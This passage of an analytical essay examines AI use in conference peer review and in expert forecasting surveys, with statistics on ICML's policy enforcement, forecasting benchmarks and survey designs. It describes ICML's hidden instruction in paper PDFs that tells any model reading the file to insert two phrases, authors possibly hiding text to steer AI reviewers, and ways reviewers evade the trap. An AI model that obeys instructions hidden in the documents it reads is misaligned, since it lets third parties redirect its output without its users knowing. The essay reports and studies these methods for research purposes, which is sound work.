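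Pangram sells AI detection, and Emi's post urges conferences to adopt it. But the company published its labels, so other researchers could check them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found 58 reviews that authors had publicly complained were AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of them fully AI-generated and only two fully human. This agreement is encouraging, although some authors may have looked up Pangram's label before complaining.

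### Did the model choose the score?

Reviews with more AI involvement had higher average scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were outsourcing their judgement, since scores would not change if AI had only reworded their opinions. This assumes that reviewers who use AI are otherwise as generous as those who don't, and that they review similar papers. A reviewer in a hurry might both use a chatbot and choose a safe, middling score herself. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also mentions earlier analyses in which AI-generated reviews were harsher, so even the direction of the effect is unsettled.

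*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared real AI-assisted reviews with reviews that models wrote alone. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used AI rated papers without detected AI text about 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, after adjustment for subject area. They were lenient mostly towards weaker papers. Models working alone gave scores that barely distinguished good papers from bad. Reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than those models, so most of them can't simply have been copying a model's score.

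The team found a similar mismatch in metareviews, in which a senior reviewer weighs the other reviews and recommends a decision. Given equal scores, AI-assisted metareviews recommended acceptance more often than human ones, while models working alone tended to be harsher. If the senior reviewers had adopted the models' decisions, their recommendations would have been harsher too.

Widespread copying should also bunch a conference's scores in the middle. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found some bunching between 2023 and 2025. The share of "clear accept" ratings fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, but the share of low ratings stayed near a third. More middling papers or more cautious reviewers would also cause bunching.

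These results mostly concern reviews with some AI text. The evidence is more mixed for the fully AI-generated reviews of 2026. Baumann and colleagues had two AI agents review 60 of that year's papers. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that models scored ICLR papers well above the human average, though GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with each paper's average human score. A score copied from a model would therefore often be too generous, but still somewhat informative.

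The real AI-written reviews were informative too. Baumann and colleagues checked how well reviews predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had both fully AI-generated reviews and other reviews. An accepted paper outscored a rejected one about 71% of the time in the AI-generated reviews, compared with 82% in the others. Part of the gap arises because most papers had more of the other reviews, and an average of more scores is more reliable. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 75% and 80%.

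The wording of the reviews weakly suggests that people contributed something. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.49 out of 1 if they were fully AI-generated and 0.47 otherwise, while the two agents' reviews reached 0.55 and 0.65. The agents' reviews may have been more alike because reviewers supplied their own points, or just because reviewers used a wider range of models and prompts than the experiment did.

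Emi's conclusion is probably right about some reviewers, but it does not follow for all 15,899 reviews. A better test would compare scores from pairs of AI-written reviews of the same paper. Scores from the two agents correlated at 0.49, while scores from pairs of actual reviewers correlated at 0.18. If most AI-written reviews gave a score chosen by a model, the correlation between their scores should be closer to 0.49.

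### What ICML caught

ICML 2026 had explicit rules on AI use in reviews and a way to catch some of the people who broke them. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 74 of the 500 past reviewers surveyed about the policy replied. About 40% of those who replied strongly preferred a ban on AI, and about 30% strongly preferred limited permission. The organisers adopted both rules and matched reviewers to papers accordingly.

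ICML's strict rule prohibited reviewers from using language models at all. Its permissive rule let them use models to understand a paper or polish a review, but forbade "delegation of judgement and critique", including asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Every reviewer under the strict rule had either chosen it or said that either rule was acceptable.

The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, telling any model that read the file to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer who uploaded the paper and pasted the output would usually submit both phrases without noticing. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had spotted the instruction and mentioned it.

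ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people under the strict rule, and deleted those reviews. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. The other 455 probably used AI this way for only some of their reviews, since someone who did so for every review would usually have been caught more often.

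ICML puts the chance of even one false flag at 0.0001. To see why, suppose a typical human review contains seven of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that it contains both phrases drawn for that paper is then (7/170,000)², or about one in 590 million. Multiplying this by the roughly 53,000 reviews under the strict rule gives about 0.00009.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They stress that its guarantee does not depend on how people write. Second-language writers are therefore at no greater risk of being wrongly flagged, unlike with many text detectors.

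ICML found that 795 of the 53,000 reviews written under its ban on AI use (1.5%) broke the rule. It announced a rate of about 1% because it divided by all reviews, including those for which some AI use was allowed. About 11,000 people reviewed under the ban, and ICML caught nearly 5% of them at least once.

### Why the true rate is higher

The scheme could catch only people who gave a model the PDF and submitted its words with little editing. It missed anyone who used screenshots, removed the odd phrases, or asked for an opinion and wrote the review themselves. Models sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it in over 80% of the organisers' tests. Correcting for a success rate of 80% would raise the estimate from 1.5% to 1.9%, but that would still cover only careless pasting. The trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

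Kim and colleagues also measured AI use by running Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews and by sending an anonymous survey to everyone who had reviewed or overseen reviews. They sent the survey in July 2026, and about 7.5% of recipients answered.

| Measure | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written (reviewers assigned to a rule at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |
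| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use that their rule forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |

The true rate under the ban probably lies between the 22.5% who admitted breaking it in the survey and Pangram's 51.8%. The survey's figure may be too low because it excluded the people ICML had caught, and others may not have wanted to admit it. Pangram's figure may be too high because ICML tolerated ordinary grammar checkers, some of which now use language models.

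Reviewers who broke the ban did not necessarily delegate their judgement. The closest figures for delegation come from the 425 survey respondents under the permissive rule. About 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The rule forbade all of these uses. A reviewer can ask for weaknesses and then reject the suggestions, but one respondent admitted that they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

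An experiment at ICML gives some evidence on whether AI use changes review scores. Among papers whose authors had allowed AI, the conference randomly moved 1,686 to the strict rule, which banned it, and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The average score was 3.31 for the moved papers and 3.32 for the others, on a six-point scale. Pangram classed 59% of the reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the others, so the ban seems to have prevented AI involvement in about 22% of reviews. If AI had raised the score in each of those reviews by a full point, the averages would have differed by 0.22, but they differed by about 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

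The AI use that the ban prevented therefore had little effect on scores, perhaps because much of it was polishing. The experiment can't show how AI affected reviews by people who used it despite the ban, and they may be the most likely to delegate their judgement. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed a more direct test for 2026, in which it planned to randomly assign reviewers, paper by paper, to work unaided or with access to a model.

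### Is it fair to set traps for colleagues?

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that setting traps on the presumption of bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. He had found hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, and initially rejected it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, thinks such traps put too much blame on reviewers and don't address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped invent the method, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews.

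*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Recht, 2026) calls the ICML scheme a sting operation in defence of a process that is already meaningless. Recht predicts that reviewers will check for hidden text next time. That prediction is probably right, and some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey already called the method obsolete.

The charge of presuming bad faith is weak against ICML, because its reviewers had accepted a clear rule and more than a fifth of respondents later admitted breaking it. The penalty is harder to defend, because rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

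The NeurIPS version could also flag reviewers who didn't use AI. According to The Transmitter, its instructions asked for phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. Atito found the same instruction in all four of her assigned papers. Rao and colleagues warn that checking for a fixed expression will repeatedly flag anyone who naturally uses it. The NeurIPS committee won't discuss the details, so it may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

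Such a trap is riskier for a survey organiser than for a major conference, because researchers who resent it can ignore the next survey invitation but still need somewhere to publish.

### How much carries over to surveys?

AI use is probably much less common in a short survey of probabilities than in peer review. ICML reviewers wrote about five reviews each, which would take about 16 hours at the three hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assume. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues took 16 minutes. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline AI use often blamed their workload. Many ICML authors were also required to review, while anyone can decline a survey.

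Reviewing a paper also involves different tasks from answering a forecasting survey. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 74% used it to polish their writing and 67% to understand the paper. Respondents asked what year machines will outperform people have no manuscript to read and little or no prose to polish.

Voluntary surveys may also attract more conscientious people. Kim and colleagues' own survey was unpaid and took a median of nine minutes. Of the reviewers who answered, 41% reported a top award for their reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Grace and colleagues offered $50, which could weaken this effect.

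Other differences make delegation more tempting in a survey. ICML reviewers have to defend their scores in discussion with colleagues who have read the same paper, but nobody asks survey respondents to defend an answer such as a 10% chance of extinction. Many researchers will also have thought less about extinction risk than about the papers in their field. And if a survey has no rule about AI, respondents don't have a reason that kept many reviewers from using it. Of the 609 ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 62% mentioned complying with the policy, while 22% mentioned independent judgement, ownership or responsibility.

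King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. An editor might reasonably prefer the better review, but better models would not solve the problem of AI-generated answers in surveys of researchers' beliefs, because those surveys are meant to measure what the researchers themselves think.

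A reasonable guess is that a few percent of AI researchers would delegate their answers to AI in a short survey that asks only for numbers. Written rationales are more like peer reviews, so AI-generated wording could be common in them even when the forecasts are the experts' own.

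## What happens to a forecasting panel when its members use AI?

Individual forecasts probably become more accurate, and they also become more alike. Whether this helps depends on the panel's purpose. An organiser who wants the best available probability that a central bank will cut rates in March should welcome help from a good model, and can check the forecast against what the bank does. But if the aim is to report what specialists believe, the panel may no longer measure that, however accurate its forecasts are.

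### What the platforms allow

Metaculus, an online platform that scores people's forecasts of well-defined events, lets competitors use AI tools "as long as the final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding". Bots cannot win prizes unless a competition specifically permits it. The rule for people is sensible, but nobody can check whether they follow it. A forecaster who reads a model's argument, finds it convincing and enters the model's number has arguably complied.

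Metaculus also runs separate tournaments for bots. It allows no human in the loop and requires developers to let its staff inspect their code. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro forecasters, who have strong records on the platform, answered 99 of the bots' questions in a separate tournament. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It is harder to prevent people from copying AI forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the platform's analyses, mentions that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models too. The comparison between Pros and bots is therefore partly a comparison of AI-assisted people with unassisted bots.

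The separation isn't complete either. Bots and people share a leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (He works with a company that makes one of the bots.)

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, says in *Not So Fast* that it uses AI for tasks from generating questions to writing reports, but always keeps people involved in client work. This account of its process doesn't establish what each forecaster does before submitting a forecast.

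Software contributed to professional economic forecasts long before chatbots did, so even the earlier forecasts were not the work of unaided experts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter, with about 40 participants. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that most of them start from quantitative models and adjust the output for current conditions.

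Nobody seems to have published a contamination rate for any forecasting panel. The closest evidence is an indirect test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared the crowd's forecasts before November 2022 with those after January 2023 on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. If forecasters had started copying models, the crowd should have moved towards the models' answers by more than the eventual outcomes would explain. It moved about 2% of the distance, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%, so the test found no clear influence.

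Spiro's study provides almost no evidence about panels today. Its later forecasts date from only about two months after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to represent the models, none of which anyone could consult at the time. The study also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

### Does a model's help make people more accurate?

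The main experiment suggests that it does, at least for members of the public. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 Prolific participants forecast six quantities in November 2023, at least five weeks before the answers were known. These included the closing value of an American transport share index, the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Participants received $5 and had a small chance of winning $100 for accuracy.

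The team randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. The first used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The third, given to the control group, used an older, weaker model and gave no direct forecasting help. Participants could ask the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants for a numerical forecast, for comments on their own forecast, or for anything else.

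Forecasters using either GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 23% more accurate than the control group. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the gain as 24% to 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six questions, and one of them strongly affected the results. Without that question, the improvement was 43% for the good assistant and 28% for the biased one.

It is surprising that a deliberately bad adviser helped at all. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the reason. One plausible explanation is that much of the gain came from looking up a starting value. Few people know even roughly how many terahashes per second the Bitcoin network computes, but a model can supply the right order of magnitude however it handles base rates. If so, such an adviser may help less when forecasters already know the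 starting value, as an economist forecasting next quarter's unemployment does, or when there is none to look up, as with the probability of human extinction.

Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, and to make the crowd's combined forecast worse by reducing the variety of opinion. Their results did not consistently support either prediction. But the experiment had six questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of variety.

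### How good is the advice now?

GPT-4-Turbo is a poor guide to the advice a forecaster can get from AI today. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points and extrapolated that the gap would close in November 2026.

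The gap between AI systems and superforecasters seems to have closed a few months early. In the July results reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems scored within statistical error of the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, the best of them, also ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

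Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for linking the 2024 forecasts to newer questions becomes less reliable with time.

Its other complaint concerns copying. The benchmark gives entrants the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no entrant had clearly beaten the price by August 2026, including the two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median.

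Metaculus provides a more current comparison because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of top bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither 2026 difference was statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

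Most panel members would consult an ordinary chatbot rather than one of these specialised systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. A typical panellist would therefore often improve her score by copying a current model's answers to ordinary questions about politics and economics.

Questions about AI itself may be an exception. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. An AI researcher who defers to a model on such questions could be replacing her own knowledge of the field with a forecast that makes the same error as everyone else's.

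### When 50 forecasts are worth fewer than five

Averaging forecasts works because errors can cancel. If one forecaster is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average is right, but if both are ten points too high, so is the average. A large panel is therefore valuable only to the extent that its members make different errors.

A standard formula gives the number of fully independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

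n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasters, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. If σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. For n_eff independent forecasters it would be σ²/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

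For 50 forecasters with *ρ* = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the panel is equivalent to about 14 independent forecasters. With *ρ* = 0.2, the denominator is 10.8 and the panel is equivalent to fewer than five. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/*ρ*. A panel of 500 would be equivalent to about 19 independent forecasters with *ρ* = 0.05 and still just under five with *ρ* = 0.2.

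Spiro says the correlation between members' errors (*ρ*) is typically 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds, so even a panel that doesn't use AI has far fewer independent opinions than members. Across 568 resolved Metaculus questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On a yes-or-no question, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, their forecasts would be uncorrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.95. Spiro took the human range from earlier research, and that range can't be compared directly with 0.77 unless the research measured errors on similar questions.

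Other evidence supports this, though more modestly. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that, on 113 Metaculus questions, the best teams combined accurate models that tended to make different errors. A panel whose members use several different models is therefore better off than one whose members all use the same chatbot.

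### How everyone can improve while the panel gets worse

Shared advice raises *ρ* because the model's error enters every forecast. Suppose 50 experts' own forecasts are typically off by 20 percentage points, with *ρ* = 0.05. Each expert then asks the same model and averages its answer with her own. The table gives illustrative figures for a model that is typically off by 10 points or by 5, assuming that its errors are unrelated to the experts'.

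| | No AI | Model off by 10 points | Model off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one expert | 20.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Correlation between experts' errors (*ρ*) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Independent opinions (n_eff) | 14.5 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

In the middle column, every expert has nearly halved her error, but the panel's average is slightly worse than before. The model is much more accurate than any one expert but less accurate than 50 of them combined, and half of its error now remains in the panel's average. In this example, the panel gains only if the model is typically off by less than about 9 points. AI systems' current standing on ForecastBench suggests that the best ones would meet such a condition on many ordinary questions. Nobody knows whether any model meets it for the long-range questions put to AI researchers.

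The experts' forecasts would also be only half as far apart in both AI columns. Readers will usually take close agreement among 50 experts as a sign that the experts know the answer, which would be a mistake in the middle column.

Experts who use different models would share less of the error. But the models have some biases in common, and averaging the forecasts does not remove those. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

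An expert can therefore be worth having on a panel even if a model forecasts better than she does. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* makes the general point that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. But adding weak forecasters can also make the combined forecast worse. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, including many poor ones, the score was −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

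### Can models replace the panel openly?

If panel members are going to consult models anyway, an organiser might replace them with models. Two studies have openly tried this with expert surveys, and their conclusions are rather different.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tests models as stand-ins for staff in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks. These staff are busy and hard to recruit. The researchers told six models the job, experience and employer type of six real professionals, then asked each model to answer a questionnaire as those people, ten times.

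The simulated answers matched the real ones poorly, and the models rarely agreed with one another. The six humans also disagreed, so this small test could not have shown a close match to any "expert view". The models' answers tended towards moderate, generic good practice, while the professionals' answers reflected where they worked.

The team then asked the models to reproduce the overall results of an earlier survey of 20 practitioners. The models got the broad shape of the answers about right but gave too much weight to options that few people had chosen. A third test used annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, with none for 2020. The models' answers barely followed year-to-year changes in practitioners' answers, even for years covered by their training data. Giarimpampa and colleagues consider models useful for trying out a questionnaire but unsuitable as a replacement for experts.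 The models were old, some were very small, and none could search the web, so a current system might follow changes better.

Hansen and colleagues had more success simulating economists. They built profiles of the participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from public information about their education, jobs and employers. They then had GPT-4o mini forecast as each participant for every quarter from 1999 to 2023, from the economic data available at the time and the panel's previous median forecasts. For most variables, the simulated forecasts one to four quarters ahead were more accurate than the real ones, though often by small margins. For the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead, the average error was 1.15 percentage points, against 1.21 for the humans.

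Three details make this less of a case for replacement than it first appears:

- **The simulation depended on the human panel.** Without the economic data and the panel's past medians, the error for GDP rose by at least 53%, and for the current quarter it was more than seven times as large.
- **The profiles hardly mattered.** Leaving out the personal details usually made no significant difference to accuracy. The simulated panel was closer to one forecaster answering many times than to 40 colleagues, and the spread and shape of its forecasts often differed from the real ones.
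- **The model may have known the outcomes.** It was bad at recalling exact past figures, which is reassuring, but it could still have known that a financial crisis was coming in 2008. In 2024, after its training data ended, the median human often beat the median simulation, though four quarters are too few to settle the matter.

A simulation that uses experts' forecasts from the previous quarter depends on experts continuing to supply them. If panellists began submitting a model's forecasts, the medians that made the simulation accurate would increasingly be copies of its own output. Hansen and colleagues recommend using models in addition to human forecasters.

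The case for replacing human forecasters with AI is stronger when the outcome will become known and human opinion is only a way to predict it. For example, a charity choosing between two programmes needs a good estimate of what they will achieve, and has little reason to care whether it came from an economist or a model. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict 3,068 results from 39 economics papers, using the researchers' preregistered plans.

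### Is consulting a model part of expert judgement?

Those who would allow AI use can point out that nobody thinks a bank's economist cheats by running an econometric model. A survey that barred her from using it would measure an ability she never uses at work. The same may soon be true of AI researchers and chatbots, if it isn't already. Good Judgment also welcomes AI if it helps reach the best probability estimate quickly. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* does not rule out this view, but it warns that answers influenced by AI can end up in the data used to train later models.

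A chatbot is less like an econometric model than it looks. Forecasters who use an econometric model choose the equations and data themselves and have to decide what to do with the output. A chatbot will give them a finished probability and the reasons for it, and thousands of people can get nearly the same answer from the same few companies' chatbots.

Copying a model's forecast also creates a practical problem, even for panels that care only about accuracy. An organiser who wants that forecast can get it directly, at little cost, and decide how much weight to give it. If 15 of 50 panellists paste it in, it gets 30% of the weight in the average though nobody chose that weight, and the organiser has paid 15 experts for a forecast that was already available.

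None of this counts against an expert who asks a model for recent data or objections to her view and then makes up her own mind. She still brings something to the panel that the model lacks, and her errors remain partly independent of the model's. The disagreement is about experts who adopt the model's number. On questions that resolve within a year or two, organisers can test whether such experts help by comparing the panel's scores with and without them. No such test is possible for the probability that AI causes human extinction, so organisers who accept adopted numbers on that question can't defend them as more accurate. They would have to argue that readers wanted to know the opinion of a researcher who defers to a chatbot.

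## How exposed are surveys of AI researchers about timelines and risk?

An outsider would find it hard to get into the main surveys of AI researchers, but an invited researcher could submit a model's answer as her own with little risk of detection. In their accounts of their methods, the organisers describe no rule on AI use and no check for AI-written answers. Such answers are probably still rare, and non-response and question wording have probably distorted the results more so far.

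### How the surveys choose and pay people

Survey organisers used personal links long before chatbots were a concern. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. About 300 received a unique link, which let the organisers see who had responded and made it hard for a stranger to answer in their place. The other 250 or so belonged to a Greek professional association that the organisers could reach only through its mailing list, and they supplied 26 of the 170 responses.

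AI Impacts uses the same control for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so the researchers then offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. Most questions asked for a number or a choice from a list, and only some respondents saw open-ended follow-ups.

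The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) demands much more of respondents. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and asks for a rationale for each. Experts earn about $167 per survey, or $227 an hour at the median completion time, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. To recruit them, Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Of the 4,013 people listed, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the other 59 experts, who weren't on the lists, probably came through recommendations, since the organisers let invitees suggest colleagues.

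Smaller surveys recruit respondents more loosely. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 respondents. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, but he also sent the link to PhD students, fellows of an AI safety programme and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. He used Claude, a language model, to extract common objections from interview transcripts, then turned them into statements for respondents to rate. This isn't contamination, because he disclosed it and the model helped write only the questions.

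The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expect of AI in 2035. They aren't AI researchers, but their answers serve a similar purpose in policy debates. Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, but don't say how the Council found the experts, how many declined or whether it paid them.

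| | Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023 | LEAP experts | Field | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | October 2023 | Monthly since June 2025 | Published 2025 | Published 2026 |
| Who could take part | Authors at six leading AI venues | Listed experts and people they recommended | Mostly NeurIPS authors | Foreign-policy experts |
| Access | Private link by email | Personal invitation | Email, some LinkedIn messages | Not described |
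| Payment | $50 | About $167 per survey, plus prizes | Not described | Not described |
| Median time | 16 minutes (estimate) | 44 minutes | Not described | Not described |
| Response rate | 15% | 7% of the main lists | 10% | Not described |
| Written answers | A few, from some respondents | A rationale for each forecast | None described | Not described |
| Rule or check on AI use | None described | None described | None described | None described |

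### What the organisers check

The 2023 survey's paper explains its recruitment and exclusions in great detail. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts added a long FAQ that answers a dozen questions about the survey's methods. It covers skipped questions, biased samples and even the wish to please funders, but not AI-written answers. Murphy and colleagues don't mention AI-written answers either when they describe how they recruit panellists, clean the data and score forecasts. The organisers may have instructions or checks that they haven't described.

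These surveys describe ways to remove bad answers, but the methods are designed for confused or careless people. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers, 3% of those about milestones, because the probability of reaching a milestone fell as the years passed, which is impossible. A current language model would rarely make this mistake, so the rule would remove few AI-generated answers.

LEAP excludes participants who average under 15 minutes per survey and whose rationales average under ten words. It requires both conditions because some panellists finish quickly by skipping questions on which they have inside information. The filter removed two experts and 35 members of the public from the first three surveys. It would not remove an expert who finished in five minutes by pasting a 90-word chatbot rationale into every box.

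LEAP's survey platform also measures how long people spend on the page, and pauses the timer when they leave. The organisers could therefore look for panellists who leave unusually often, although reading a paper in another tab would look the same as asking a chatbot. Because the timer pauses, the 44-minute median excludes any time spent with a chatbot in another window.

Human and AI judges score participants' rationales to award the prizes. Murphy and colleagues keep the criteria secret so that participants can't game them. If the AI judges favour prose that sounds like their own, the prizes reward participants for having a model polish their text. No published data show whether this happens.

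### Exposure by route

The ratings below are judgements based on each survey's design and date, because nobody has published a contamination rate for any of them.

| Survey | Invented expert | Agent answers for an invitee | Invitee pastes a model's judgement | Help with ideas or wording | Views formed by talking to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Very low | None | None | None | None |
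| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2022 | Very low | None | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| The same survey, 2023 | Very low | Almost none | Low | Low | Low |
| The same survey, 2024 | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| LEAP experts, 2025–26 | Very low | Low | Low to moderate | High | High |
| LEAP's public sample | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Field | Low | Very low | Low | Low | Moderate |
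| CFR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | High |

**Invented experts.** An invented researcher would have needed a paper at one of the six venues to be invited to the 2023 survey. LEAP's referral rules are a little looser. A recommended person must fit one of the panel's categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations, or 300 for a PhD student or postgraduate researcher. Such credentials are much harder to fake than the LinkedIn pages that fooled journalists.

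LEAP's public sample is more exposed because it comes from CloudResearch Connect, a crowdsourcing platform where Zhang and colleagues found that about one respondent in ten failed at least one test for AI agents. The organisers chose people who had worked hard on earlier projects, so the rate is probably lower in LEAP's sample. But AI-generated answers could still make the gap between the public and experts look wider or narrower than it is. For example, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

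**Agents.** The October 2023 survey took place two years before Westwood's demonstration, but every wave of LEAP has run since capable agents became available. LEAP's platform lets panellists drag points on a chart, which might hinder some agents, but panellists can also type the numbers into ordinary text boxes.

Personal links don't stop respondents from pasting in AI judgements, and researchers could already ask ChatGPT for an estimate in October 2023. Perhaps 1% of the answers to that survey were delegated, about the rate of AI help that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. The comparison is loose because AI researchers started using chatbots early but needed the payment less than Prolific participants did.

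LEAP experts have stronger incentives both to delegate their forecasts to AI and to make them themselves. Accuracy prizes reward anyone who copies a better forecaster, and spending 44 minutes a month on forecasts is a burden for a busy professor. But they agreed to forecast every month, and many are well known for their views on AI. It seems plausible that they delegate a few percent of forecasts, but the share could easily be higher on questions outside an expert's field, such as when an economist forecasts a coding benchmark.

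**Help with ideas or wording.** Evidence from peer review suggests that LEAP's experts probably use AI much more for writing their rationales than for making their forecasts. Only 8% of the rationales exceed 200 words, so many would be too short for reliable detection. Murphy and colleagues use the rationales to explain why experts disagree. If models supplied many of the arguments, Murphy and colleagues would be presenting those arguments as the experts' reasons, even if every forecast was the expert's own.

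**Views formed by talking to models.** No survey design can close this route, which makes recent surveys harder to compare with older ones.

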